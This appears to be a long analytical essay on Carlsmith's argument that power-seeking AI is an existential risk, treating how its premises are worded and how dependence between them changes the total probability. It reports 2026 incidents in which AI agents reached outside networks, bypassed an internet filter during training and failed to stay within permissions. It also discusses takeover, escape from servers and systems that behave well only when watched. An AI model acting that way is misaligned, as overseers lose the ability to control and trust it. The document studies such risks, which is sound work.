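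The incident didn't test the hardest kind of correction. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains, the agents reached outside networks, but their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still turn them off. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. There is less reason to be confident that people could correct a rogue AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI laboratory. They showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models.

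AI companies did change their plans. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's August 2026 article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with restrictions on its cybersecurity abilities.

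On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

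Shelving a new model costs a company a great deal, so these decisions count against Soares's prediction that people would waste every warning. They also show how much the response depended on each company's judgement. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's February 2026 report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The September incident, which came soon after OpenAI resumed training, fits Carlsmith's worry about repairs that leave the cause in place, though one further incident can't establish that this happened.

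Governments have done less to bind the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that OpenAI wanted binding rules. 80,000 Hours also lists questions from Congress and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. As of 7 October, the voluntary accord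 was still the main federal response.

How far success with small failures carries over to large ones depends more on what people learn from each incident than on the first success. If people have a 99% chance of containing each serious attempt, their chance of containing a hundred in a row is only 37%. But if they learn from each attempt, so that the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves every time, they have a 98% chance of containing all of them, however many there are. If AI systems improved faster than the safeguards, the chance of containing each attempt would fall instead.

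The record is also biased because it includes only detected attempts. The evidence from 2026 bears more directly on premise 4 than on premise 5. Effective responses to small incidents make a trillion-dollar disaster less likely, but premise 5 is conditional on that disaster occurring.

### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 depends on counting a future as open to civilization only if civilization could realistically reach it after humans have lost power. Otherwise, even a wonderful future would count as open, because AI systems in control of the world could choose to create one. Carlsmith compares this with his own freedom to jump out of a window, which is an option he has but won't take.

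Aschenbrenner would roughly halve the probability of catastrophe given disempowerment. He thinks people would fight hard against AI systems with terrible goals and probably win. The systems that did take over would therefore tend to be ones that people hadn't much minded, such as one that maximises economic output, properly understood, but neglects opera. He also thinks AI might develop better values than ours, since evolution was a crude process and still produced human morality.

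Carlsmith answers that in most worlds where the first five premises are true, people wanted to stop the takeover and couldn't. He also doubts that a slightly wrong goal would have only mild results. Economic output is correlated with human welfare today, but it might not be if a powerful system maximised output. Nor does he expect a system trained to maximise clicks to acquire human morality merely because its training was as crude as evolution.

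Aschenbrenner's first point is about correction. Takeovers will be rare and mostly harmless if correction is easy, but more common and more harmful if it is hard. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about premise 5 because correction looks harder should therefore also become more pessimistic about premise 6.

Premise 6 leaves open whether humans should rule forever. Carlsmith thinks some AI systems may deserve moral concern and may eventually have fair claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them could turn out to be right. He wants people to make that choice deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

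## Where the wording of a premise assumes the next one

A premise can be worded so that accepting it means accepting part of the next. If the first premise counts only systems that plan, anyone who accepts it has already accepted something about agency. Premises can also be connected by facts about the world, as in Soares's claim that nearly any AI system able to make a serious bid for power would also succeed, which better evidence about technology could refute. Connections in wording are easy to miss because each premise still reads like a separate claim and gets its own probability. Someone who misses one may count the same doubt twice, leave it out, or multiply probabilities estimated for different questions.

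### Definitions that combine several properties

Carlsmith's first premise is about APS systems, which plan by definition. Someone who suspects that capable systems won't plan can therefore give a lower probability to premise 1, because engineers may never learn to build systems that do, or to premise 2, because people may not need them.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of highly capable systems by 2070 and a 50% chance that those systems will also be strategically aware planners. If the forecaster counts the 50% under feasibility, premise 1 gets 45% and premise 2 gets 100%. If it is counted under incentives, the premises get 90% and 50%. The product is 45% either way. But a forecaster who applies the same doubt to both premises will answer 45% and 50%, and get 22.5%. One way to catch this double counting is to write each reason for doubt as a sentence under a single premise. If the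 same sentence appears under both, one of the two reductions has to be removed.

People also disagree about what belongs in the definition. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares replaces APS systems with a broader concept: AI systems whose thinking is long and deep enough to give them access to the most dangerous technologies. By "AI systems" he means something more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will. He warns that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith may come from this difference. Carlsmith left the part about human will out of his definition because he didn't want to assume an answer to whether such systems would be aligned. Someone who takes "alien" to mean "not on our side" will treat a forecast of capability as a forecast of misalignment too, even though a mind can think in alien ways and still serve people well.

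Readers can also put the same hope under different premises. Soares suspected that Carlsmith was leaving room for systems that always defer to humans and so don't count as agentic planners. Carlsmith answered that a perfect butler makes plans, has objectives and understands its situation, so it is an APS system. The hope that developers will build perfect butlers therefore belongs under premise 3, as a hope about alignment, though a reader who thinks of butlers as tools would put it under premise 2.

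In his answers to Open Philanthropy's reviewer questions, Garfinkel suggested a neater definition of an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. This merges capability with strategic awareness, but it also moves part of link D into premise 1, because the prediction is accurate only if the actions really would probably work. Carlsmith had avoided this by measuring capability against today's world. He wanted to allow for a future in which APS systems exist but gain little power because everyone else has improved their defences. He also pointed out that a system that generates plans without using them to pursue anything could meet Garfinkel's definition, which therefore assumes less about B than the original.

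Even an agreed definition can be read in several ways. Strategic awareness, for example, comes in degrees. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to review Carlsmith's argument. One gave different forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two forecasts in the published results.

Averaging each step's probability across readings can distort the total. Suppose that on a loose reading, the first two premises together have a probability of 90%, and the remaining premises, given those, have 5%. On a strict reading, the figures are 30% and 15%. Both readings give a total of 4.5%, because the extra systems that the loose reading includes are harmless. Averaging each step gives 60% and 10%, which multiply to 6% instead of 4.5%.

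A reader can test a definition by substituting it into the next premise and trying to describe a system that meets the definition but makes the premise false. If no such system is imaginable, the definition already assumes the premise. Carlsmith's definition passes this test because his electrical grid system could meet it without ever considering a plan to seek power.

### A disposition that depends on the setting

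Carlsmith defines practical PS-alignment by the inputs a system will in fact receive, so the same system can have it in one setting and lack it in another. The term can mislead because it sounds like a fixed trait.

He gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Bob's employer pays him but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages theft, so Bob does the work. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without the employer knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, the law would discourage him less. More skill could therefore be enough to make Bob steal, even if what he wants stayed the same.

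The amount of use also matters, because the definition rules out unintended power-seeking on any input the system receives. Suppose a system seeks power on one input in a million, at random. In a trial with 1,000 inputs, it has a 99.9% chance of never doing so and thus of counting as practically PS-aligned. Over ten million inputs, the same system's chance is about 1 in 22,000.

The definition also doesn't require the power-seeking to be serious. Garfinkel's example is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows human instructions. Premise 3 could be true because of systems like this, which would be a reason to give premise 4 a lower probability.

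Carlsmith also defines a stricter property, full PS-alignment, which covers every physically possible input. Even this property depends on capability, because it concerns the system with the abilities it has or could gain from its inputs. Some writers instead ask whether a system would stay safe if it could bring about any outcome it liked. Carlsmith doubts that this question has a clear answer, because there may be no single "omnipotent" version of a system, or even of himself. Retraining doesn't count as an input, just as a soldier's loyalty doesn't have to withstand brain surgery, so a fully PS-aligned model could lose the property in its next upgrade.

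Nobody can estimate link C without first assuming something about A and D, because the estimate depends on how capable the system is, what it can reach and who is watching it. Good monitoring, for instance, may deter a system from seeking power, which makes it practically PS-aligned and counts against premise 3. The same monitoring might stop a system that does seek power, which counts against premise 5. A forecaster who trusts monitoring can easily give it full credit both times. But monitoring has probably worked badly in any world where premise 5 applies, so it deserves less credit the second time.

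One can expose this dependence by imagining the same system with internet access, without its supervisor, or twice as good at hacking. If the probability that it seeks power changes, an estimate of that probability is incomplete unless it specifies those conditions. The probability would change for most humans too. Carlsmith observes that few people find it worth devoting themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

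### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Many versions of the argument use the word "intelligence" where Carlsmith lists tasks. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word changes its meaning halfway through. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

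The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. The second premise is a short form of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim about goals.

Writers who defend the first premise usually use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the range of abilities humans have, but at a much higher level. Those who defend the second mean instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of the word, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the two senses differ.

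If "intelligence" has the same sense in both premises, one of them becomes doubtful. If it means general intelligence, the doubtful premise is the second. Humans can reflect on their goals and give some up for ethical reasons, so a system that far exceeds humans in every domain should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the doubtful premise is the first. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

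In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But considering a claim doesn't mean accepting it, and intelligence also helps an agent reject false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If the system values only winning at Go, killing everyone isn't bad by its own standard unless doing so makes it lose a game.

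Häggström says the same about an AI system that wants to make paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for choosing between the goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system changes its goal, and offers it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The system then changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

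Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the system has a stable final goal. The reply would fail if moral facts existed independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but thinks it should get some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three conditions held, humans might not be safe. He cites Bostrom's example of a morality that requires maximising pleasure, in which case the system might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

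Häggström answers the charge that the argument can't use one meaning throughout, but Müller and Cannon's question about goals remains as a question about whether capability and goals are linked. Perhaps whatever makes a system broadly capable also tends to improve its goals. If so, P(C|A,B) should be lower for more capable systems. The orthogonality thesis can't rule this out, because it covers only which combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to moving from that theoretical possibility to a claim that overstates the chance of hostile AI. Carlsmith similarly notes that intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if any combination is possible in principle, a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers.

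Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, in which a system that revises its goals might end up with one of a limited number of final goals. Developers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they could still try to choose a starting point that leads to a good final goal.

A reader can test for a change of meaning by replacing "intelligence" with its definition everywhere and checking that the conclusion still follows. Carlsmith's argument passes this test because his capability premise names specific tasks, and he says the argument depends very little on the word. The word "can" needs the same check. If an argument later changes "can" to "will" or "probably will", it needs evidence about the systems people are likely to build.

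### Whether the capable system is the one that seeks power

"Some AI systems are highly capable" and "some AI systems seek power" don't imply that any highly capable system seeks power, just as some animals can fly and some weigh five tonnes, but none does both. Carlsmith's premise 4 avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it is about "some deployed APS systems", and all APS systems are capable by definition. But people can still make the mistake when they cite evidence for the premise. If one company's model breaks records at hacking and another company's model resists shutdown in a test, neither result shows a model that does both.

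A claim about "some" systems also becomes easier to satisfy as the number of systems grows. If each of 1,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of seeking power in unintended ways, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they are all copies of one model with the same possible flaw, either all of them fail or none do, and the chance of failure is 0.1%.

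The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but the dangers differ. If failures are independent, the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand, so people would almost certainly have at least 995 other systems to help them. If the systems share a flaw, failure is much less likely, but when it happens no system is left to help. Independence therefore makes it likely that some system seeks power and less likely that the attempt succeeds.

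Suppose that only ten of the 1,000 systems are capable enough to threaten anyone. The table shows three ways of spreading the risk among them, each with an average chance of failure of 0.1% per system.

| How the risk is spread | At least one of the 1,000 fails | At least one of the ten capable systems fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally, with independent failures | 63% | 1% |
| Equally, with one shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% |
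| Only among the ten capable systems, with independent failures | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, it is certain that some systems are capable and fairly likely that some system seeks power. Multiplying those two probabilities gives 63%, but the chance that some system is both capable and power-seeking is only 1%. In the last row, the two descriptions apply to the same systems, and the chance is 65%. A low average failure rate is reassuring only if the failures aren't concentrated among the most capable systems.

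Carlsmith's premise 5 says that the power-seeking scales "in aggregate", so no single system has to be strong enough to disempower humanity. But anyone estimating the premise's probability then has to decide whether many separate gains in power would add up to disempowerment. A similar difficulty arises within a modular system, where the whole may have the capability while one part has a faulty objective. That part might steer the rest, or the other parts might block it.

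A system may have a dangerous ability and seek power without using that ability to get it. Carlsmith gives the example of a great hacker who is a poor writer and tries to gain power through journalism. A broadly skilled AI system might likewise plan strategically only on a narrow range of inputs. To establish the combination, an argument has to describe a single system that uses its dangerous ability to seek power. Evidence that one system has the ability and a different system seeks power does not establish it.

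### Conditional and unconditional readings

Thorstad's unconditional versions of Carlsmith's premises still refer to earlier premises, with phrases such as "some such misaligned systems" and "such disempowerment", so a later premise can hardly be true unless the earlier ones are. Someone who estimated the probability of each premise and multiplied the results would count the doubt about feasibility six times.

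A reader who turns the premises into "if … then" statements can make the opposite mistake. In elementary logic, such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Read this way, "if there is a trillion-dollar AI disaster, AI will go on to disempower humanity" is true in every future without such a disaster, so its probability is high mainly because the disaster is unlikely.

The table applies the three readings to Carlsmith's 2021 credences. Its figures for the unconditional reading depend on the assumption that each premise can be true only if all the earlier ones are.

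| Premise | Given the earlier premises | Unconditional | "If … then" as in elementary logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 87% |
| 3. Practical alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 68.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking costs over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 92.7% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 91.9% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 99.7% |
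| Product | 5.1% | 0.003% | 33% |

All three columns describe the same beliefs, but only the numbers in the first are suitable for multiplying together. Taking even one premise from the wrong column can change the result a lot. For example, using the second column for the fifth premise and the first column for the rest gives 0.7%.

Whether the premises are read as conditional also affects which of them an objection counts against. Thorstad mentions several objections that he doesn't pursue, including doubts about whether powerful enough AI is technologically feasible by 2070. Those doubts count against nearly all the premises if they are unconditional, but only against the first if they are conditional. On the conditional reading, a sceptic who also wants to reject premise 5 has to explain how people would keep or regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

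A person can check which reading they are using by imagining that they have learned all the earlier premises are true. If their estimate would change, it didn't already assume those premises, so it is unconditional and doesn't belong in the product.

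## How dependence between links changes the total probability

Multiplying the links' marginal probabilities gives the right total only if the links are independent, meaning that learning some of them hold doesn't change the probability of the others. Otherwise the product can be too low or too high, depending on how the links are connected.

The original links are awkward for showing this, because D already includes the other three. These looser versions could each be true or false whatever happens to the others:

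- Capability: AI systems come to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
- Agency: Developers' methods produce systems that pursue goals.
- Disposition: Developers' methods don't keep agents from seeking power.
- Irreversibility: Society lacks the means to take power back from AI systems that seek it.

All four together amount roughly to the original chain.

### The range that marginals allow

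Suppose someone gives each of these four claims a probability of 50%. The probability that all four are true can then be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how the claims are related. It is 6.25% if they are independent, and 50% if they are all true in the same half of possible futures. It is zero if capability and agency never occur together, which would happen if developers reach high capability only by methods that don't produce agents.

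For any number of links n, the limits are:

highest total = the smallest marginal probability

lowest total = the sum of the marginal probabilities − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative

The upper limit holds because several things can't all happen more often than the rarest of them. The lower limit comes from adding up each link's chance of being false. If four links each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 40%, so the chance that all four are true is at least 60%.

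| Probability of each of four links | Lowest total | Total if independent | Highest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 65.6% | 90% |

Dependence therefore changes the total most for people who think every link is unlikely. The highest possible total is a thousand times the total under independence if each link has a probability of 10%, but less than 1.4 times that total if each has a probability of 90%.

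Carlsmith's six credences range from 40% to 95%. Each is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so multiplying them gives his total of 5.1%. If they were instead unconditional probabilities of six separately worded claims, the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on how the claims are related.

### World-types and shifting weights

To narrow that range, one has to ask what would make several links true together. A simple method is to divide the possible futures into types and give each type a weight, which is the probability that the actual world is of that type. If the links are independent within each type, ordinary multiplication works there, and the total is a weighted average:

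total = sum over types w of: weight(w) × P(A|w) × P(B|w) × P(C|w) × P(D|w)

This is a mixture model. The links are independent within a type, but they are not independent for someone who doesn't know which type of world they live in. When a link turns out to hold, that person should shift weight towards the types that predicted it. By Bayes' rule, the new weight after A holds is:

new weight(w) = old weight(w) × P(A|w) ÷ P(A)

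P(B|A) is then the average of P(B|w) across the types, using the new weights. The same step gives the later conditional probabilities.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each of the four links has a probability of 90% in a dangerous world and 10% in a safe one, and the links are independent within each world. Each link's marginal probability is 50%, so multiplying the four marginals gives 6.25%. The true total is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is 32.8%. The table shows how the conditional probabilities produce this total.

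| Links that have held so far | Weight on the dangerous type | Probability of the next link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 90% | 82% |
| Two | 98.8% | 89% |
| Three | 99.9% | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives 32.8% again, apart from rounding. They level off at 90% because by then the world is almost certainly dangerous, and each link still has a 10% chance of failing in a dangerous world.

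Nearly all of the 32.8% comes from the dangerous type, since the safe type contributes less than 0.01 percentage points. A forecaster with these beliefs would learn more by investigating which type of world this is than by refining the estimate for any single link. The error from multiplying marginals is also proportionally larger when the dangerous type is less likely. If its weight is 20%, each link has a marginal probability of 26%, and multiplying these gives less than 0.5%, while the true total is 13%.

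A common cause raises the total this much only if it changes the links' probabilities a lot. If the two types had probabilities of 60% and 40% instead of 90% and 10%, the true total would be 7.8%, not far above 6.25%. With 70% and 30%, it would be 12.4%. So pointing out that fast AI progress would affect several links is not enough to show that a low total is badly wrong. One also has to say how much the links' probabilities differ between the fast and slow worlds.

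The assumption that links are independent within a type can fail. For example, dangerous worlds might include some with fast AI progress and some with slow progress, and speed might affect several links at once. Splitting the type in two by speed would address this. With enough splits, a mixture can represent any pattern of dependence, but each split adds a weight and a new set of probabilities to estimate.

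### Dependence in the world and dependence in beliefs

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that if the first steps of the argument come true, some underlying force probably connects all the steps, so the later conditional probabilities should be very high. Carlsmith agreed with the general point and suggested three candidates for this force: a fast or concentrated takeoff, "general civilizational incompetence", and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

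Fast AI progress affects several links at once. It makes highly capable systems more likely by any given date, leaves researchers less time to learn how to align them, and gives governments less time to react. Incompetent institutions also affect more than one link. They might let companies deploy systems that nobody has tested properly, and might then fail to contain them.

Carlsmith's remaining candidate is that Yudkowsky is right. Carlsmith thinks that the difficulty of alignment is "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with when capable AI arrives and how well civilisation responds. A government's competence and a training method's reliability, for example, don't affect each other. But Yudkowsky and people who think like him make pessimistic predictions about all of these things, so if they turn out to be right about one, that is some reason to trust them about the rest.

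Carlsmith's reply gives an extreme example of such a connection in beliefs. Someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. These events have nothing to do with each other, and you should give the prediction almost no credence. But if you did win the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should take the rest much more seriously, because the predictor might have uncanny foresight.

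The mixture model covers both kinds of dependence, because a type can be a world with fast progress or a world in which a particular school of thought is right. The arithmetic is the same, and a person's total probability should reflect both, but the practical consequences differ. If fast progress connects the links, slowing it could make several of them less likely at once. But if only a school's reputation connects them, discrediting its forecast of AI progress may justify less worry about alignment without making alignment any easier.

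How much learning about one link should change belief in another depends on what rival schools predicted about both. Suppose pessimists expect fast progress and hard alignment, while sceptics expect slow progress and easy alignment. Each school gives a 90% probability to each outcome it expects. Someone who trusts both schools equally and then sees fast progress should raise the probability of hard alignment from 50% to 82%.

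A third school, the optimists, expects fast progress and easy alignment. If all three schools get equal weight, fast progress counts against the sceptics but supports the optimists as much as the pessimists, so the probability of hard alignment rises only from 37% to 48%. Someone who leaves the optimists out will treat every advance in capability as stronger evidence of danger than it is.

A school's success with one prediction is better evidence for its other predictions if the same reasoning produced them. A forecaster who correctly predicted fast progress by extrapolating spending on computer chips has shown skill at that kind of extrapolation, which gives little reason to trust the forecaster's opinion of what agents will want. The success would be better evidence for that opinion if the forecaster had derived both from a single theory of how training works.

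### When dependence lowers the total

Discussions of dependence often assume that it raises the risk, but it can also lower it. For two links, the exact relation is:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C) + covariance

The covariance is positive if C tends to be more likely in worlds where A is more likely, and negative if C tends to be less likely there. In the example with two types at 90% and 10%, the covariance is +16 percentage points, which raises the probability that any two links both hold from 25% under independence to 41%.

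The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, suggested a connection with the opposite effect. He suspects that knowing how to build APS systems is closely connected with understanding the goals and motivations of AI. If so, in most cases where engineers manage to build such systems, they would also know how to give them acceptable goals.

As a made-up example, suppose engineers have an even chance of understanding machine motivation. If they do, they have a 90% chance of building capable agents, and alignment has a 10% chance of being hard. If they don't, the figures are 10% and 90%. Each claim still has a marginal probability of 50%, but the covariance is now −16 points, and the probability that capable agents exist and are hard to align is 9%. Learning that engineers had built capable agents should lower the probability of hard alignment from 50%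 to 18%.

The agents of 2026 are some evidence against Wallace's suggestion. He doubted that developers would teach AI systems their goals through anything as crude as training data, yet companies build today's agents roughly that way, by training on data and rewards, and still have trouble keeping them within their permissions. Wallace could answer that these agents are not yet APS systems and that the remaining work will require the understanding he had in mind. But that answer becomes less convincing with each capable agent built without that understanding.

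The same cause can also make one link more likely and another less likely. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) considers a "seed AI", a system that can repeatedly improve itself. If people build it early, the hardware and software of the time may make its improvement slower and easier to contain, but people will also have had less opportunity to make its goals safe.

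Suppose the seed AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If it arrives early, containment fails 40% of the time and its goals are unsafe 80% of the time. If it arrives late, these figures are swapped. If the two failures are independent once the arrival time is fixed, both occur 32% of the time in either case, but multiplying their 60% averages gives 36%. Delaying the seed AI would make containment failure more likely and unsafe goals less likely, without changing the probability of both.

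### Making the shared factor a premise

Carlsmith thinks a well-formulated argument makes any factor that connects its premises a premise itself. His example is Donald Trump's chance of winning a party nomination. If that chance depends on whether Trump is a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should directly estimate the probability that he is, and also allow for him winning even if he isn't.

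Applied to AI, with F for fast and concentrated progress, this gives:

total = P(F) × P(chain|F) + P(not F) × P(chain|not F)

If fast progress has a probability of 30%, and the chain has a probability of 30% with it and 3% without it, the total is 9% + 2.1%, or 11.1%. Someone who made fast progress a required premise would count only the 9%. Splitting the total this way can show where a disagreement lies, because two readers can agree on both conditional totals and disagree only about how likely fast progress is. But it helps only with factors that someone has thought of. The number of combinations also grows quickly, with three yes-or-no factors already giving eight.

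### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that could combine to cause it. Engineers have used them for nuclear power plants and many other systems. Events in the tree are connected by AND gates, which require everything below them to happen, and OR gates, which require only one thing below them to happen.

Barrett and Baum built a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The catastrophe requires six conditions. A self-improving AI must be able to become superintelligent, people must build a seed AI, and containment must fail. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on its unsafe goals. The tree has no separate condition for agency, so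 a reader who doubts link B would have to express that doubt elsewhere.

Multiplying marginal probabilities at an AND gate assumes independence, just as it does in a chain. Barrett and Baum avoid this assumption for now by assigning no numbers, but their account of takeoff, the period of self-improvement, shows that some conditions are connected. A fast takeoff gives people no opportunity to intervene, which makes containment harder. It also rules out one proposed way of making goals safe, in which trainers reward and punish the AI while it grows.

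Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. Containment fails 90% of the time in a fast takeoff and 30% in a slow one, and attempts to make goals safe fail 80% of the time in a fast takeoff and 40% in a slow one. Each failure has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying those chances gives 36%, but the chance of both failures is 42%. To get 42%, a fault tree has to treat the fast takeoff in both branches as the same event.

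Measures to reduce risk can also connect branches. Barrett and Baum show review boards influencing both whether people build a seed AI and whether they use containment. A good board could make several conditions less likely, but one that gave in to pressure from companies might fail at both jobs, so an analyst shouldn't count its effects as independent protections.

The structure of a tree can be uncertain, as can its probabilities. Barrett and Baum don't know whether safe goals require measures both before and during takeoff, or if either is enough. They mark gates with this kind of uncertainty "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility. If each set of measures has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 9% when either set is enough and 51% when both are necessary. Giving the two possibilities equal weight puts the chance at 30%.

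### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a shortcut for failures that redundant parts share. They estimate what fraction of a part's failures come from causes that would disable the other parts too, and call this fraction the beta factor, β. For two barriers that each fail with probability p, a common approximation is:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose developers test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards, and that testing and monitoring each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both miss it 1.81% of the time, with 1% coming from shared failures and 0.81% from independent ones (9% × 9%). Once testing has failed, the chance that monitoring also fails is then about 18% instead of 10%. A system that behaves well only when it recognises that people are watching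 could cause such a shared failure.

Even a small beta factor limits how much extra barriers can help. Adding a third barrier of the same kind lowers the chance that all of them fail from 1.81% to 1.07%, but adding more can't lower it below 1%, the chance that the shared cause disables them all. Developers would do better to find a barrier without the same weakness, even if it fails more often by itself.

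The beta-factor shortcut doesn't cover negative dependence, and it treats a shared cause as disabling every barrier at once. Engineers can estimate beta from records of valves and generators that failed together. There are no comparable records for barriers against advanced AI, so anyone who uses a beta factor there has to guess its value.

### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far AI alignment techniques share weaknesses. They begin with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. With a beta factor of 10%, meaning that a tenth of each technique's failure probability comes from a cause that makes all ten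 fail together, it would be about one in a hundred. That is a tenth of the probability under perfect correlation, but 100 million times the probability under independence.

Dung and Mai then check seven real or proposed techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, systems that pretend early in training to be aligned, and tasks whose results are no easier to judge than to produce. Three of the techniques are easy to adopt: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system. These three might all fail under the same five conditions, which Dung and Mai explain by noting that all three fit into the same standard training process.

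Techniques that depart further from this process have different weaknesses, but companies tend to give up more by using them. Bengio's non-agentic Scientist AI avoids most of the seven conditions, but its systems would probably be less capable than ordinary ones for some time, so companies have a strong incentive not to use it. Competition could therefore act as a common cause of failure, because it pushes companies towards the techniques that require them to give up less, which are also the ones most likely to fail together.

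Combining debate with representation engineering is a more affordable possibility. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Dung and Mai think the two techniques have largely complementary weaknesses, although nobody has shown that debate works in practice. Like every other technique they examine except Scientist AI, both remain vulnerable if a system learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves badly in new situations.

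They call their analysis exploratory, and it does not measure correlation. They count a condition as a weakness if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together. If each fails 30% of the time under the shared condition, and the failures are otherwise independent, both fail only 9% of the time under that condition. The effect on the total probability also depends on how likely the condition is. The comparison covers training and design but leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which have more to do with whether people could stop a misaligned system later. It is therefore mainly relevant to link C, where it gives a good reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar training methods but little indication of what number to use instead.

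### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent several shared causes at once. It is a diagram in which each node is a claim or quantity, and arrows run to each node from its "parents", the nodes its probability depends on. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A common cause is a node with more than one arrow leading out of it.

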